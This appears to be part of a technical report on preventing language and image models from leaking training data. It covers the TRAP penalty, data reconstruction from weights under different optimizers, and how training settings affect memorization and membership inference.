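The weight w sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is the advantage the model may have before the penalty starts. This ε is unrelated to the epsilon of differential privacy. The penalty leaves a token's gradient unchanged below the threshold and multiplies it by 1 − w above it. A weight of 0.5 halves the pressure to learn the token, a weight of 1 removes it, and a weight of 2 reverses it, so that training lowers the token's probability.

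The comparison with the reference determines which tokens to penalize, so engineers don't have to label the sensitive text in advance.

The threshold also limits the probability of a whole secret. If each of its L tokens has an advantage of at most ε, then:

probability under the released model ≤ e^(L × ε) × probability under the reference

For five tokens and ε = 0.1, the factor is e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the reference gives a five-token secret a probability of 1 in 100,000, the released model gives it at most 1.65 in 100,000. The bound holds only where training kept every token below the threshold, which the penalty encourages but doesn't ensure. It also assumes that the reference hasn't memorized the secret, but it could have if both halves of the data contained copies.

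### How TRAP compares with other defenses

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared TRAP with about a dozen alternatives, including the goldfish loss, RelaxLoss, dropout, weight decay and differentially private training. They also tested LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, whose number depends on a parameter called the rank.

One test used student essays containing 772 pieces of personal information, such as names and email addresses. Another used 2,000 examples based on job applications. In 20 of these, the model had to give the applicant's favorite number, which was random and appeared nowhere in the application, so the model could only learn it by memorizing it.

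For each method, the table shows one setting from among its best trade-offs. Leakage is the highest of four scores that measure how well training secrets can be told apart from unseen ones, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect separation. With so few secrets, chance alone can produce values of up to about 0.17 on the essays and 0.27 on the applications.

| Method | Essays, test loss | Essays, leakage | Applications, test loss | Applications, leakage |
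|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | about 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.012 | almost 1 |
| Goldfish loss, one token in three left out | 3.59 | 0.52 | 0.025 | 0.72 |
| RelaxLoss | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.028 | 0.60 |
| Differentially private training | 3.73 | 0.17 | 0.050 | 0.14 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3.36 | 0.21 | 0.007 | 0.51 |
| TRAP, w = 2 | 3.52 | 0.16 | 0.015 | 0.08 |
| TRAP with LoRA, rank 64, w = 1 | 3.37 | 0.17 | 0.008 | 0.14 |

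Most of the alternatives either left leakage high or made the model much worse at its task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues attribute this to what each method limits. RelaxLoss limits confidence, but a model can be confident about a token because it has learned a real pattern. Differentially private training limits large gradients, but a token can have a large gradient because it is hard to predict. Comparing the model with a reference separates these cases from memorization more directly.

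LoRA did better than the other alternatives. On the essays, it came close to TRAP with a lower test loss, and combining the two gave the best overall result. On the applications, LoRA with rank 1 reached a leakage of 0.17 and a test loss of 0.0098, again without a penalty. These results are too close to TRAP's to say which is safer, but LoRA doesn't need a reference model.

TRAP raised test loss more on a harder task. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights to diagnose patients from 20 case reports. The undefended model had a test loss of 2.28, and leakage stayed around 0.9 with weight decay alone. TRAP cut leakage to 0.38 at a test loss of 2.64, and to 0.24 at a test loss of 2.92. LoRA reached 0.24 only at a test loss of 3.11.

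The choice of reference model also matters. When the reference was the model before fine-tuning, the penalty applied to almost everything the model learned from the task, and the released model became less useful but still leaked. Training two models together, each penalized against the other, cut leakage on the essays only from 0.71 to 0.46. Both models raised the same probabilities at the same time, which closed the gap between them without removing the memorization.

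TRAP requires training a reference model and increases the computation of the main training run by at most about a third. The released model learns from only half of the data, but in these tests it still had a better trade-off than the alternatives that trained on all of it. If the penalty is too strong, the model can assign training secrets a lower probability than unseen ones, which also gives an attacker a clue.

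TRAP gives no formal guarantee, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows the defense and trains shadow models with it. Chen and Pattabiraman tested HAMP against such attackers, and an engineer could do the same for TRAP before releasing a model.

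## Optimizer, weight decay and the recovery of training data from weights

Attackers can reconstruct training data from weights because long training brings a classifier's weights into a known relationship with a few of its training examples. The optimizer and the amount of weight decay affect how closely the weights follow that relationship and how much attackers can learn from it.

### Why a few examples determine the weights

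Consider a classifier with two classes, labeled +1 and −1. The model's output f(x) is a single number whose sign gives the predicted class, so y f(x) is positive when the prediction matches the label y. With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss:

loss = log(1 + e^(−y f(x)))

Once the model classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can always lower this loss further by enlarging the weights. The weights therefore keep growing, but their proportions converge.

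Each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^(y f(x))), which shrinks quickly as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. This factor is about 8,000 times as large at y f(x) = 9 as at y f(x) = 18. Late in training, almost all the change in the weights comes from the examples on the margin, where y f(x) is smallest.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* bases its attack on a theorem about where this process leads in homogeneous networks. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer network of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero, makes the output eight times as large. Networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, are not homogeneous.

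Suppose that gradient descent takes very small steps and at some point classifies every training example correctly. The proportions of the weights then approach a solution of a maximum-margin problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² while keeping y_i f(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. The theorem promises only that the weights meet the problem's first-order conditions, so they may not be the best possible solution. One of these conditions, called stationarity, is the one that helps an attacker:

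θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇f(θ; x_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0

The gradient ∇f(θ; x_i) is the rate at which the model's output on example i changes with each weight. The multiplier λ_i is zero for every example that is not on the margin, so the weights are a weighted sum of the gradients at the margin examples alone.

### A case with two weights

In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the gradient for an example is the example itself. Suppose the training points are (2, 1) with label +1, (−1, −2) with label −1, and (3, 3) with label +1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies all three constraints is w = (1/3, 1/3). It gives the first two points a margin of exactly 1 and the third a margin of 2. The stationarity equation then reads:

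(1/3, 1/3) = 1/9 × (2, 1) + 1/9 × (1, 2)

The second term is the point (−1, −2) multiplied by its label. The third point has a multiplier of zero, so deleting it or moving it to (5, 5) would produce the same weights.

An attacker who sees only these two weights cannot recover the points, because the equation has two known numbers and six unknowns (four coordinates and two multipliers). A single training point at (1.5, 1.5) would have produced the same weights, and so would the pair (3, 0) and (0, 3). Every linear model has this problem because it has only one weight for each input coordinate.

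A large network may have enough weights to make its training images recoverable. The networks in the 2022 attack had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and were trained on 500 images. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each, such a network has about 4.1 million weights, and each weight gives one equation. The 500 images and their multipliers make up about 1.5 million unknowns, so there are more equations than unknowns. This makes recovery plausible but doesn't guarantee it, since different sets of images can still satisfy the same equations.

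### Recovering pictures from small networks

The attacker solves the stationarity equation by trial and correction:

1. Create at least twice as many candidate pictures as the training set could contain. Fill them with random noise, assign half to each class, and give each one a random multiplier.
2. Compute the weighted sum of gradients that these candidates would produce in the model.
3. Adjust the candidates and multipliers to bring the sum closer to the actual weights, with penalties for negative multipliers and for impossible pixel values.
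4. Repeat for 100,000 steps, then rerun the whole search with other settings.

The researchers first tried this on 20 points in a plane and recovered all of them, with some noise. They then trained networks on 500 pictures to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, or odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST. The attack recovered dozens of the training pictures, slightly noisy but clearly recognizable. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions were of pictures on the margin.

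The conditions favored the attacker. Training ran for a million passes over the data, and the first layer started from extremely small weights, which probably helped the network approach the theoretical limit sooner. The researchers also identified successful reconstructions by comparing the candidates with the real pictures. An attacker without those pictures would have to judge by eye which candidates are real and which are noise.

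### How weight decay helps the attacker

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) found in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* that weight decay lets the reconstruction attack recover training pictures from networks with ordinary starting weights, where it had recovered nothing without weight decay. At some strengths of weight decay, the attack recovered considerably more pictures than it did from networks with tiny starting weights.

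The reason follows from the update rule for gradient descent. With weight decay, training settles when the gradient of the loss and the decay term cancel out, so that ∇L(θ) + λθ = 0. If L is the logistic loss summed over the training examples, rearranging gives:

θ = (1/λ) Σ c_i y_i ∇f(θ; x_i), with c_i = 1/(1 + e^(y_i f(x_i)))

This has the same form as the stationarity equation, with the pull of each example divided by λ as its multiplier. Without weight decay, the equation holds only in the limit of infinite training, and the weights can still be far from that limit when the loss is tiny. With weight decay, it holds approximately once training settles, and it also applies to other losses. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered images from networks trained on regression losses, which measure how far an output is from its target.

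Buzaglo and colleagues also compared the margins of networks trained on 100 pictures with different amounts of weight decay. Some amounts put more pictures on the margin, which were the ones the attack could recover. Test error hardly changed, so an engineer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference. Weight decay also made the attack work on a small convolutional network, where the 2022 version had failed.

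Engineers often add weight decay to reduce overfitting, and the next section covers its effect on membership inference. An engineer who plans to publish the weights has to consider both membership inference and the recovery of training data, because a setting that protects against one may make the other easier.

The number of classes and the size of the training set also affected how much the attack recovered. It recovered 101 recognizable pictures from a network trained to sort 500 CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes, compared with 40 from a network trained to sort 500 pictures into two. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that more classes put more examples on the margin. Larger training sets were harder to recover. The attack could recover all of a 10-picture training set from fairly narrow networks, but at most 8% of a 500-picture set.

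Their largest network trained on 5,000 pictures and had about 130 million weights, more than eight times the number of unknown pixel values. The attack recovered only a few dozen pictures, although most of the 5,000 were on or near the margin. Having more equations than unknowns is therefore not enough for the search to succeed. The counts may also be inflated, because the researchers used the real pictures to select the closest candidates, which they then averaged.

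### Why SGD, Adam and Muon leave different traces

The equation above describes plain gradient descent. Habani and colleagues studied other optimizers, which also tend toward maximum-margin solutions, but with the size of the weights measured differently.

Unlike SGD, Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by an estimate of its usual size, so all the weights move by similar amounts. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the step so that it changes the matrix about equally in every direction. In the maximum-margin problem, each optimizer then keeps a different quantity small, called its margin norm:

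| Optimizer | Margin norm |
|---|---|
| SGD | The length of the whole weight vector |
| Adam | The largest single weight, ignoring its sign |
| Muon | The most that any layer's matrix can stretch an input |

A linear model with a single training point shows what this difference does. The table gives the weights that each norm leads to for two possible points, both labeled +1:

| Training point | Weights under SGD's norm | Weights under Adam's norm |
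|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0.40, 0.20) | (0.33, 0.33) |
| (2.5, 0.5) | (0.38, 0.08) | (0.33, 0.33) |

Under SGD's norm, the weights are proportional to the training point, so an attacker can recover its direction. Under Adam's norm, different training points can lead to the same weights, which reveal only the signs of the coordinates and the sum of their absolute values. Muon would match SGD here, because their norms are the same when a layer has only one row of weights.

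Habani and colleagues call the underlying property **weight-specificity**, the number of independent quantities about the weights that the optimizer's side of the stationarity equation fixes. For SGD, the attacker's sum of gradients has to match the proportions of all the weights. For Muon, the sum has to match the directions in which each matrix stretches its input most, which fixes at least 1,998 numbers for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. For Adam, the sum has to be zero except at the largest weights, where it must have the right signs, so the condition fixes no continuous quantity.

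A second result explains why Adam's equation is hard to solve. Training with Adam's norm tends to push many weights to the same maximum size, and the equation gives little information about those weights. Under a technical condition, the attacker has at most one useful equation for each picture on the margin, but a CIFAR-10 picture and its multiplier make up 3,073 unknowns.

### The reconstruction experiments

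To compare the three optimizers, Habani and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 500 pictures. The tasks were to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, and to classify all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They attacked each network with an equation suited to its optimizer and matched the reconstructions with the real pictures.

They scored each match by structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means identical, and treated scores above 0.4 as recognizable. Their main measure, SSIM@30, is the average over the 30 best matches. An average over all the pictures could flatter an attack that produces blurry, generic images, while SSIM@30 shows whether it recovers particular ones. The table gives the results without any penalty for unrealistic pictures:

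| Task | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.431 | 0.346 | 0.249 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.551 | 0.229 | 0.138 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.534 | 0.383 | 0.207 |

Muon's scores were above the recognizable level on all three tasks, and Adam's were far below it. Test accuracy differed by at most three percentage points between optimizers on each task, so Adam's resistance to data recovery came with little or no loss of accuracy in these tests.

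Habani and colleagues then added penalties that favor realistic pictures, such as ones that discourage abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. Muon still scored highest under every penalty, reaching up to 0.660. Adam's score on the two-class CIFAR-10 task rose from 0.138 to 0.238 with all the penalties combined. The researchers attribute this increase to the candidates looking more like photographs in general, since the penalties contain no information about the particular training pictures.

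Two details of the experiment make the size of Muon's lead uncertain. The researchers used Muon only for the middle weight matrix and SGD for the first and last layers, so SGD trained about three quarters of the weights in the "Muon" networks for CIFAR-10 and a little under half in those for MNIST. They also attacked the SGD networks with the original equation, which lets the search reduce its error by shrinking the multipliers toward zero without making the pictures more accurate. Their new equation for Muon avoids this flaw, so a better attack on SGD might narrow the gap.

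### Why the gap between Muon and SGD can shrink

Muon leaked the most training data because it approaches its limiting solution much faster than SGD, which should leak the most if only weight-specificity mattered. Muon and Adam brought the training loss to around 10⁻⁷ within 10,000 steps, while SGD needed a million. When an SGD network is still far from its limit, its weights don't yet satisfy the stationarity equation that the attacker is solving.

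Habani and colleagues tested this by training all the networks to a loss below 10⁻⁸ on the two-class CIFAR-10 task. They penalized impossible pixel values in these attacks. SSIM@30 was then:

| Training pictures | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.585 | 0.449 | 0.181 |
| 100 | 0.698 | 0.623 | 0.149 |
| 500 | 0.613 | 0.234 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 0.419 | 0.300 | 0.120 |

SGD came close to Muon with 100 pictures but remained far behind with 500, although its loss was just as low. This is possibly because, as Buzaglo and colleagues describe, the proportions of the weights may not have settled even when the loss is tiny. The gap also depended on the shape of the network. With three or four hidden layers, SGD and Muon were within 0.03 of each other even with 500 pictures.

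According to the paper's introduction, SGD matches or exceeds Muon in some architectures, but Muon had the higher SSIM@30 in every reported configuration. Its lead was sometimes negligible. Adam's lower leakage is the more dependable result, since its score was less than half of the best optimizer's in every configuration.

Adam's resistance to data recovery has no formal guarantee. The theory assumes that Adam's stability constant, a small number that prevents division by zero, is negligible. When the constant dominates, Adam behaves like gradient descent, and the trained weights may reveal as much as they would with SGD. This could happen late in training, as the gradients become very small. The analysis also covers only attacks that apply the stationarity equation to the final weights. An attacker with copies of the weights saved earlier in training, query access or a generator of realistic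 images might do better.

### What the attacker has to know about the data

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the stationarity equation can have infinitely many solutions, some arbitrarily far from the real training data. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, though two of its three authors co-wrote *No Prior, No Leakage*.

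The two-weight example shows how these false solutions arise. The points (2, 1) and (1, 2), both labeled +1, can merge into (1.5, 1.5) without changing the weighted sum. That point can split into (3, 0) and (0, 3), or into (1001.5, −998.5) and (−998.5, 1001.5). All these sets lead to the same weights, and all their points lie on the margin, so knowing the margin's size would not help the attacker.

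Refael and colleagues proved that points can merge and split in the same way in two-layer ReLU networks if the points involved activate the same units. The false points can move any distance if the training data leaves some direction of the input space unused. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every MNIST picture, the first layer learns nothing about that pixel, so an attacker could make it very bright in one false picture and equally negative in another without affecting the equation.

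These proofs show that false solutions exist, but not that an attack will find them, which depends on where the search starts. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 artificial points at a distance of 1 from the origin, then started the search at various distances from it. Every search satisfied the equation about equally well, but the recovered points were further from the real ones when the search began further away.

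They also shifted the pixel values of CIFAR-10 pictures before training, without telling the attacker. After a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions only vaguely resembled a few training pictures. After a shift of 5, recovery failed completely.

The attacker has the final weights and the architecture in every paper, and the papers differ mainly in what else the attacker can assume. The 2022 attack also used the known range of pixel values, both for its starting guesses and for a penalty. Habani and colleagues left out only the penalty for their main results, which they describe as using no image prior. Their search still began with small pixel values, and they chose its starting scale and other settings to give the highest SSIM@30, which can only be computed with the real training images. When Refael and colleagues removed knowledge of the range itself, the attack failed.

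Someone attacking a photo classifier would normally know the range of its pixels, so the attack's failure without this knowledge offers little reassurance. Refael and colleagues suggest adding a secret shift to the training data as a defense, but note that an attacker might infer the shift from the model. The shift would also be hard to keep secret in a published model, because every user has to apply it to new inputs.

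The two lines of work also reach different conclusions about long training. Refael and colleagues conclude that networks closer to the theoretical limit are harder to attack, because the false solutions can then lie further from the real data. In the 2022 experiments, however, more training improved the reconstructions. Both can be true, because a converged network may allow more false solutions while an attacker who starts in the right range still ends up near the real pictures. Longer training is therefore not a reliable protection.

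### What carries over to large models

These attacks worked on small networks without skip connections, trained for many steps on at most 5,000 images without data augmentation. Large language models differ in almost every respect. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens has about 1,900 tokens per weight, so the stationarity equation could not determine its training data even if training reached the limit. Fine-tuning on a few hundred records is closer to these conditions, but none of these papers tested the attack on text.

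The choice between Adam and Muon still matters for language models, because several developers have used Muon for leading models. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested how readily models memorize text that has no pattern. They divided 40 million tokens of web text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and shuffled the tokens within about half of the blocks. A model can continue ordinary text partly by using the patterns of language, but it can continue a shuffled block only from memory.

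They trained a model of about 123 million weights from scratch with Muon, with SGD, and with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. They then gave each model 128 tokens from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 8 exactly:

| Optimizer | Shuffled text continued exactly | Ordinary text continued exactly | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 12.2% | 44.8% | 1.143 |
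| AdamW | 7.0% | 49.8% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 1.3% | 60.3% | 2.310 |

Models trained with Muon memorized more shuffled text than those trained with the other optimizers, and they began earlier in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because each Muon step changes a weight matrix in nearly all directions at once, which gives the model more room to store unrelated details. The Muon models also reached the lowest training loss, so part of the difference may come from a closer fit to the data.

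The higher scores of SGD and AdamW on ordinary text probably include a good deal of memorized text, because the test passages came from the training data and a model that had learned only general patterns would rarely produce eight tokens exactly. Liu and colleagues instead treat the scores as a sign that models trained with these optimizers learned the patterns of language better. On this evidence, Muon may be riskier for random strings, such as passwords and account numbers, while models trained with SGD and AdamW may reproduce more of the ordinary prose in their training data.

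The researchers ran this experiment to explain a problem they had seen in fine-tuning. Their Muon model started with a lower loss than their AdamW model on math problems, but ended slightly behind after fine-tuning on them. They did not measure memorization in the fine-tuned models, so the link to fine-tuning is a hypothesis.

Avoiding Muon also has drawbacks. After pretraining, the Muon model had a loss of 2.974 on held-out web text, compared with 3.010 for the AdamW model. Switching a Muon model to AdamW for fine-tuning has a drawback too, because models in these experiments kept more of their earlier abilities for the same gain on the new task when fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining.

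### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an add-on to an ordinary optimizer. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favors flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Engineers use SAM because flat solutions often work better on new data.

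Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, report that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) substantially reduces membership leakage throughout training. They trained groups of image classifiers for 400 epochs, saved a copy every 10 epochs, and tracked how often an attacker could correctly identify each image as a training example. They expected SAM to help because flatter solutions might involve less memorization.

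In the same study, AdamW and ordinary SGD had similar effects on membership leakage, so Adam's advantage over SGD in the reconstruction experiments may not extend to membership inference. Reconstruction uses the pattern of the weights, while membership inference relies mostly on the model's confidence.

Flat solutions may not always leak less. According to Feldman's long-tail argument, rare examples are the ones a model most needs to memorize. If SAM improves accuracy partly by getting more of these examples right, it may expose the people behind them more, even while average leakage falls. *On Memorization and Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim et al., 2023) examines this side of the method. An engineer who adopts SAM for accuracy should run LiRA on the finished model at a low false-positive rate, and check the rare records separately, before counting SAM as a privacy measure.

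## Learning rate, training length and regularization

The learning rate, batch size and number of epochs control how closely a model fits each training example, and regularization limits that fit. Engineers usually choose these settings by watching the loss on held-out data. Choosing them this way also reduces leakage of training data, but it protects rare and unpredictable details, such as phone numbers, the least.

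### Fine-tuning experiments that change one setting at a time

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how ordinary training settings affect memorization by fine-tuning language models with no defense and changing one factor at a time. Most runs used Pythia, an openly published family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They used the essays, job applications and medical cases from their comparison of defenses:

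- **Essays.** The model trains on 3,268 student essays and learns to predict every token, including the personal details.
- **Job applications.** The model learns to copy an applicant's email address, phone number and postal address out of a long synthetic file.
- **Medical cases.** Each published case report comes with an invented patient identifier, and the model learns to give the diagnosis.

To test for memorization on the last two, the researchers again gave the model only the identifying details, without the file or case report. For the essays, they started the model's context after the previous mention of a personal detail, so that the model could not copy it.

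Leakage again runs from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect separation of training secrets from unseen ones). Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are averages over several methods of scoring a secret.

### How long to train

The researchers trained many configurations twice. One run stopped at the best-validation checkpoint, where held-out loss was lowest, and the other continued well past it. The longer run leaked more in the large majority of cases. Leakage kept rising until about ten times the best-validation epoch, then leveled off. If held-out loss is lowest after epoch 3, for example, memorization can keep growing until about epoch 30.

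The table shows averages over 35 configurations of the job-application task, which varied in difficulty and in the number of applicants:

| Measure on the secret | Best-validation checkpoint | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of training secrets compared with unseen ones | 2.6 times | 111.6 times |
| Exposure, which can be at most 6 | 2.36 | 3.60 |
| Secrets that the model ranks above every decoy | 8.0% | 27.1% |

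Each of these measures got worse in 32 or 33 of the 35 configurations. Averaging over every token of the example, instead of only the secret, showed worse scores for the longer run in only 24 configurations, so it understated the damage.

Some of the longer runs overfit so badly that engineers would not release the resulting models. On the essays, for example, one model's held-out loss rose from 3.5 to 11.1. The comparison between shorter and longer runs matters more when engineers train for a fixed number of epochs or choose the checkpoint by accuracy, which can stay flat while the model grows more confident about its training data.

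A model stopped at its lowest held-out loss still memorizes some training data, and the exact stopping point can affect how much. In two runs of the 1-billion-weight model on the essays, held-out loss after epochs one and two differed by less than 0.02, but the leakage of the selected checkpoints differed by about a factor of two. When two checkpoints have nearly the same held-out loss, the earlier one is safer.

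### Learning rate and batch size

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that a higher learning rate led to more memorization in 14 of the 15 series of runs they compared, even though every run stopped at its own best-validation checkpoint. They tested in two ways whether this happened because larger steps carry training further before it stops.

Runs with higher learning rates did not stop later. On the essays, the smallest model memorized least at the lowest rate, even though it trained for nine or ten epochs at that rate and three to five at the higher ones.

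At the same training loss, models trained at lower learning rates still leaked less on the medical cases when the score was the probability of the secret. Even after training loss had fallen to about zero in every run, the scores at the lowest and highest rates differed by 0.3 to 0.4.

The gap was about 0.1 or less with the target reference advantage (TRA) score, which compares the model with one trained on the other half of the data. A higher learning rate makes both models more confident, and the comparison cancels out that shared increase. On the essays, raising the rate took the probability score from near chance to about 0.5, while the TRA score rose only from about 0.45 to 0.6. A low learning rate therefore protects secrets better against an attacker who has only the released model than against one who can also train a good comparison model.

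Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test why larger steps make a model retain more of its training examples. They suggest that a large step stores more of an example's details before updates from other examples can erase them. The main drawback of a lower rate in these experiments was longer training. It did not hurt held-out loss, which also got worse as the rate rose, slowly at first and then sharply at the highest rate.

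Batch size affects how much each example influences a training step. In one experiment on medical cases, the model took a step after every example instead of after every batch of 16. It memorized as much in one epoch as it did in 70 epochs with normal batches at the same learning rate, and its held-out loss was worse. On essays, which are long documents with only a few sensitive tokens, the model memorized less in one epoch of single-example steps than in several epochs of normal training.

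These runs tested only the extreme case of one example per batch, but they suggest that an engineer who cuts the batch size should also lower the learning rate.

### Task difficulty, dataset size and model size

To vary the difficulty, the researchers replaced the contact details in the job applications with a portal number, which a hidden rule computed from six details in the file. They wrote five rules, ranging from a small lookup table to a long sum with a remainder, and kept the files identical.

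The models learned only the easiest rule well enough to apply it to new applicants. With that rule, held-out loss stopped falling between epochs 15 and 53, and the models memorized almost nothing because they could work out the numbers. With the harder rules, held-out loss reached its lowest point within ten epochs. After that, the models could reduce their training loss only by linking each number to the applicant's name and application number. With one of the harder rules, models trained for 150 epochs could reproduce 15% to 20% of the training applicants' numbers without seeing their files.

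An engineer can look for memorization by checking a model's accuracy on new records, one output field at a time. If the model cannot predict a field on new records, any success on that field in the training data probably comes from memorization.

Smaller datasets also led to more memorization. After long training on job applications from 20 applicants, the model gave training secrets about 5,500 times the probability of unseen ones. With 2,198 applicants, the ratio was only 2.7. Extra passes over the data did not explain this on the essays or job applications, because training did not stop later on smaller sets. On the medical cases, the smallest sets trained for a few more epochs, which may account for part of the effect.

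Model size had no consistent effect at the best-validation checkpoint. On the essays, the 1-billion-weight model memorized the most when all sizes used the same learning rate, but less than the 70-million-weight model when its rate was one-tenth of that used for the smaller models. With 20 medical cases, leakage rose from about 0.3 at 70 million weights to about 0.8 at 410 million and above, but each result came from one run with 20 secrets. Claims that larger models leak more or less are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the learning rate and the stopping rule.

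### Why early stopping protects rare secrets least

Early stopping works on the average held-out loss, so the most common kind of example largely decides when training ends. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested what this does to rare examples with mixed sets of 2,000 job applications, like the one in their comparison of defenses. In most examples the model has to copy contact details, and in a few it has to give the applicant's random favorite number. With 20 of these rare examples, training goes as follows:

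1. In the first epochs, the model gets better at copying contact details, and held-out loss falls.
2. The model cannot learn a rule for the favorite numbers. It can reduce its loss on these 20 examples only by storing the numbers.
3. Copying keeps improving for several more epochs, so early stopping lets training continue. Each epoch gives the model another look at the 20 numbers.
4. Training stops when copying no longer improves. By then, the model has stored much of what it needs to recognize the numbers.

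The average held-out loss can fall even as a model becomes much worse at a rare task. Suppose that in one epoch the loss falls by 0.05 on the common 99% of examples and rises by 2 on the rare 1%. The average then changes by 0.99 × (−0.05) + 0.01 × 2, or about −0.03.

As a control, the researchers trained models on the 20 rare examples alone. Held-out loss was lowest after one epoch, since there was nothing general to learn. Training on the mixture ran for about ten epochs. They then divided the probability each model assigned to the secrets by the probability its reference model assigned. This ratio was 66 times higher in the mixture than in the control for the model with 70 million weights, and 15 times higher for the one with 160 million. The results varied widely between runs, so only the rough size of the effect is reliable. When the rare examples made up 5% to 10% of the set, models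 trained on the mixture memorized about as much as the control models.

A similar experiment put 20 medical cases among 2,000 job applications. The fine-tuned model gave the diagnoses 4,417 times the probability that its reference model did, compared with 5.1 times when it trained on the 20 cases alone. When the majority task was impossible to learn, training stopped after three or four epochs and the ratio stayed near 1. This supports the explanation that the easy majority task keeps training going. A run with a low learning rate trained for 129 epochs and stayed near chance, so the number of epochs is not the only factor.

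The effect did not appear in larger models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, because they learned the easy task within one or two epochs. It also disappeared when the targets for the rare examples were long written explanations instead of short labels. Each of these mixtures of medical and job data was tested in one run.

Ordinary documents can have the same structure. A phone number in an essay is unpredictable, while most of the text around it follows patterns that the model can learn. On the job applications, where the model trained only on the contact details, leakage stayed flat until the best-validation epoch. On the essays, leakage rose from the start, so the model began to memorize the personal details before it had learned the essays.

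### Regularization and transfer learning in image classifiers

On image classifiers, ordinary regularization reduced leakage far more. Jebreel and Sánchez ran the Likelihood-Ratio Attack (LiRA) on the two CIFAR-10 recipes described at the start of this report and on other datasets. They also tested transfer learning, in which training starts from a network that has already learned from a larger dataset. They took EfficientNet-V2, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it for five epochs with strong regularization:

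| Dataset and recipe | Loss ratio | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first recipe | 71.0 | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, more regularization | 1.88 | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, regularization and transfer learning | 1.36 | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, first recipe | 10.16 | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, more regularization | 1.50 | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, regularization and transfer learning | 1.84 | 83.6% | 2.4% |
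| Purchase100, first recipe | 1.70 | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| Purchase100, more regularization | 1.22 | 93.2% | 0.8% |

Regularization alone slightly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Purchase100, while transfer learning raised it on both image datasets. Some of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from changing the architecture. With a pretrained ResNet-18, the architecture used in the other CIFAR-10 recipes, the attack found 0.8% of members and accuracy was 95.1%.

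Transfer learning adds a second dataset, and Jebreel and Sánchez attacked only the pictures used for fine-tuning. The finished network may still leak information about its pretraining pictures, though this matters less if they are public. An engineer who pretrains on private data has to test for leaks of that data as well.

When the loss ratio is low, it is only a rough guide to leakage. On CIFAR-100, transfer learning leaked less than regularization alone despite having a higher ratio. On Purchase100, the attack still identified 4.5% of members at a ratio of 1.70.

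Jebreel and Sánchez also varied the types of regularization separately, using a different network on CIFAR-10 and a version of LiRA that uses one fixed variance for all records:

| Recipe | Loss ratio | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: flips, shifts and blanked-out patches | 26.1 | 93.8% | 5.9% |
| Rotations, color changes and pasted patches instead of blanked-out ones | 1.59 | 93.7% | 1.9% |
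| 25% dropout | 3.07 | 92.2% | 2.2% |
| 50% dropout | 1.75 | 90.0% | 1.0% |
| Weight decay of 0.005 instead of 0.0005 | 2.10 | 92.2% | 1.4% |
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 1.38 | 89.3% | 0.5% |

With stronger image augmentation, attacks identified about two thirds fewer training-set members, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points, the smallest loss from any of the changes. Dropout and weight decay could reduce leakage further, but with a larger loss of accuracy.

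Weight decay was effective only within a narrow range. Leakage was slightly lower at 0.00005 than at 0.0005, and at 0.05 the network barely learned, reaching 18.9% accuracy. Stronger weight decay can also help an attacker reconstruct training data from the weights, so the setting that performs best against LiRA may be a poor choice for a model whose weights will be published.

### Why the same tools barely protect secrets in text

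Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that dropout, weight decay and gradient clipping barely reduced the memorization of sensitive details. With each method, the highest of the four leakage scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.90 for the 1-billion-weight model and 20 medical cases. These results differ from those on images mainly because the two studies started from different models, scored different records and trained differently.

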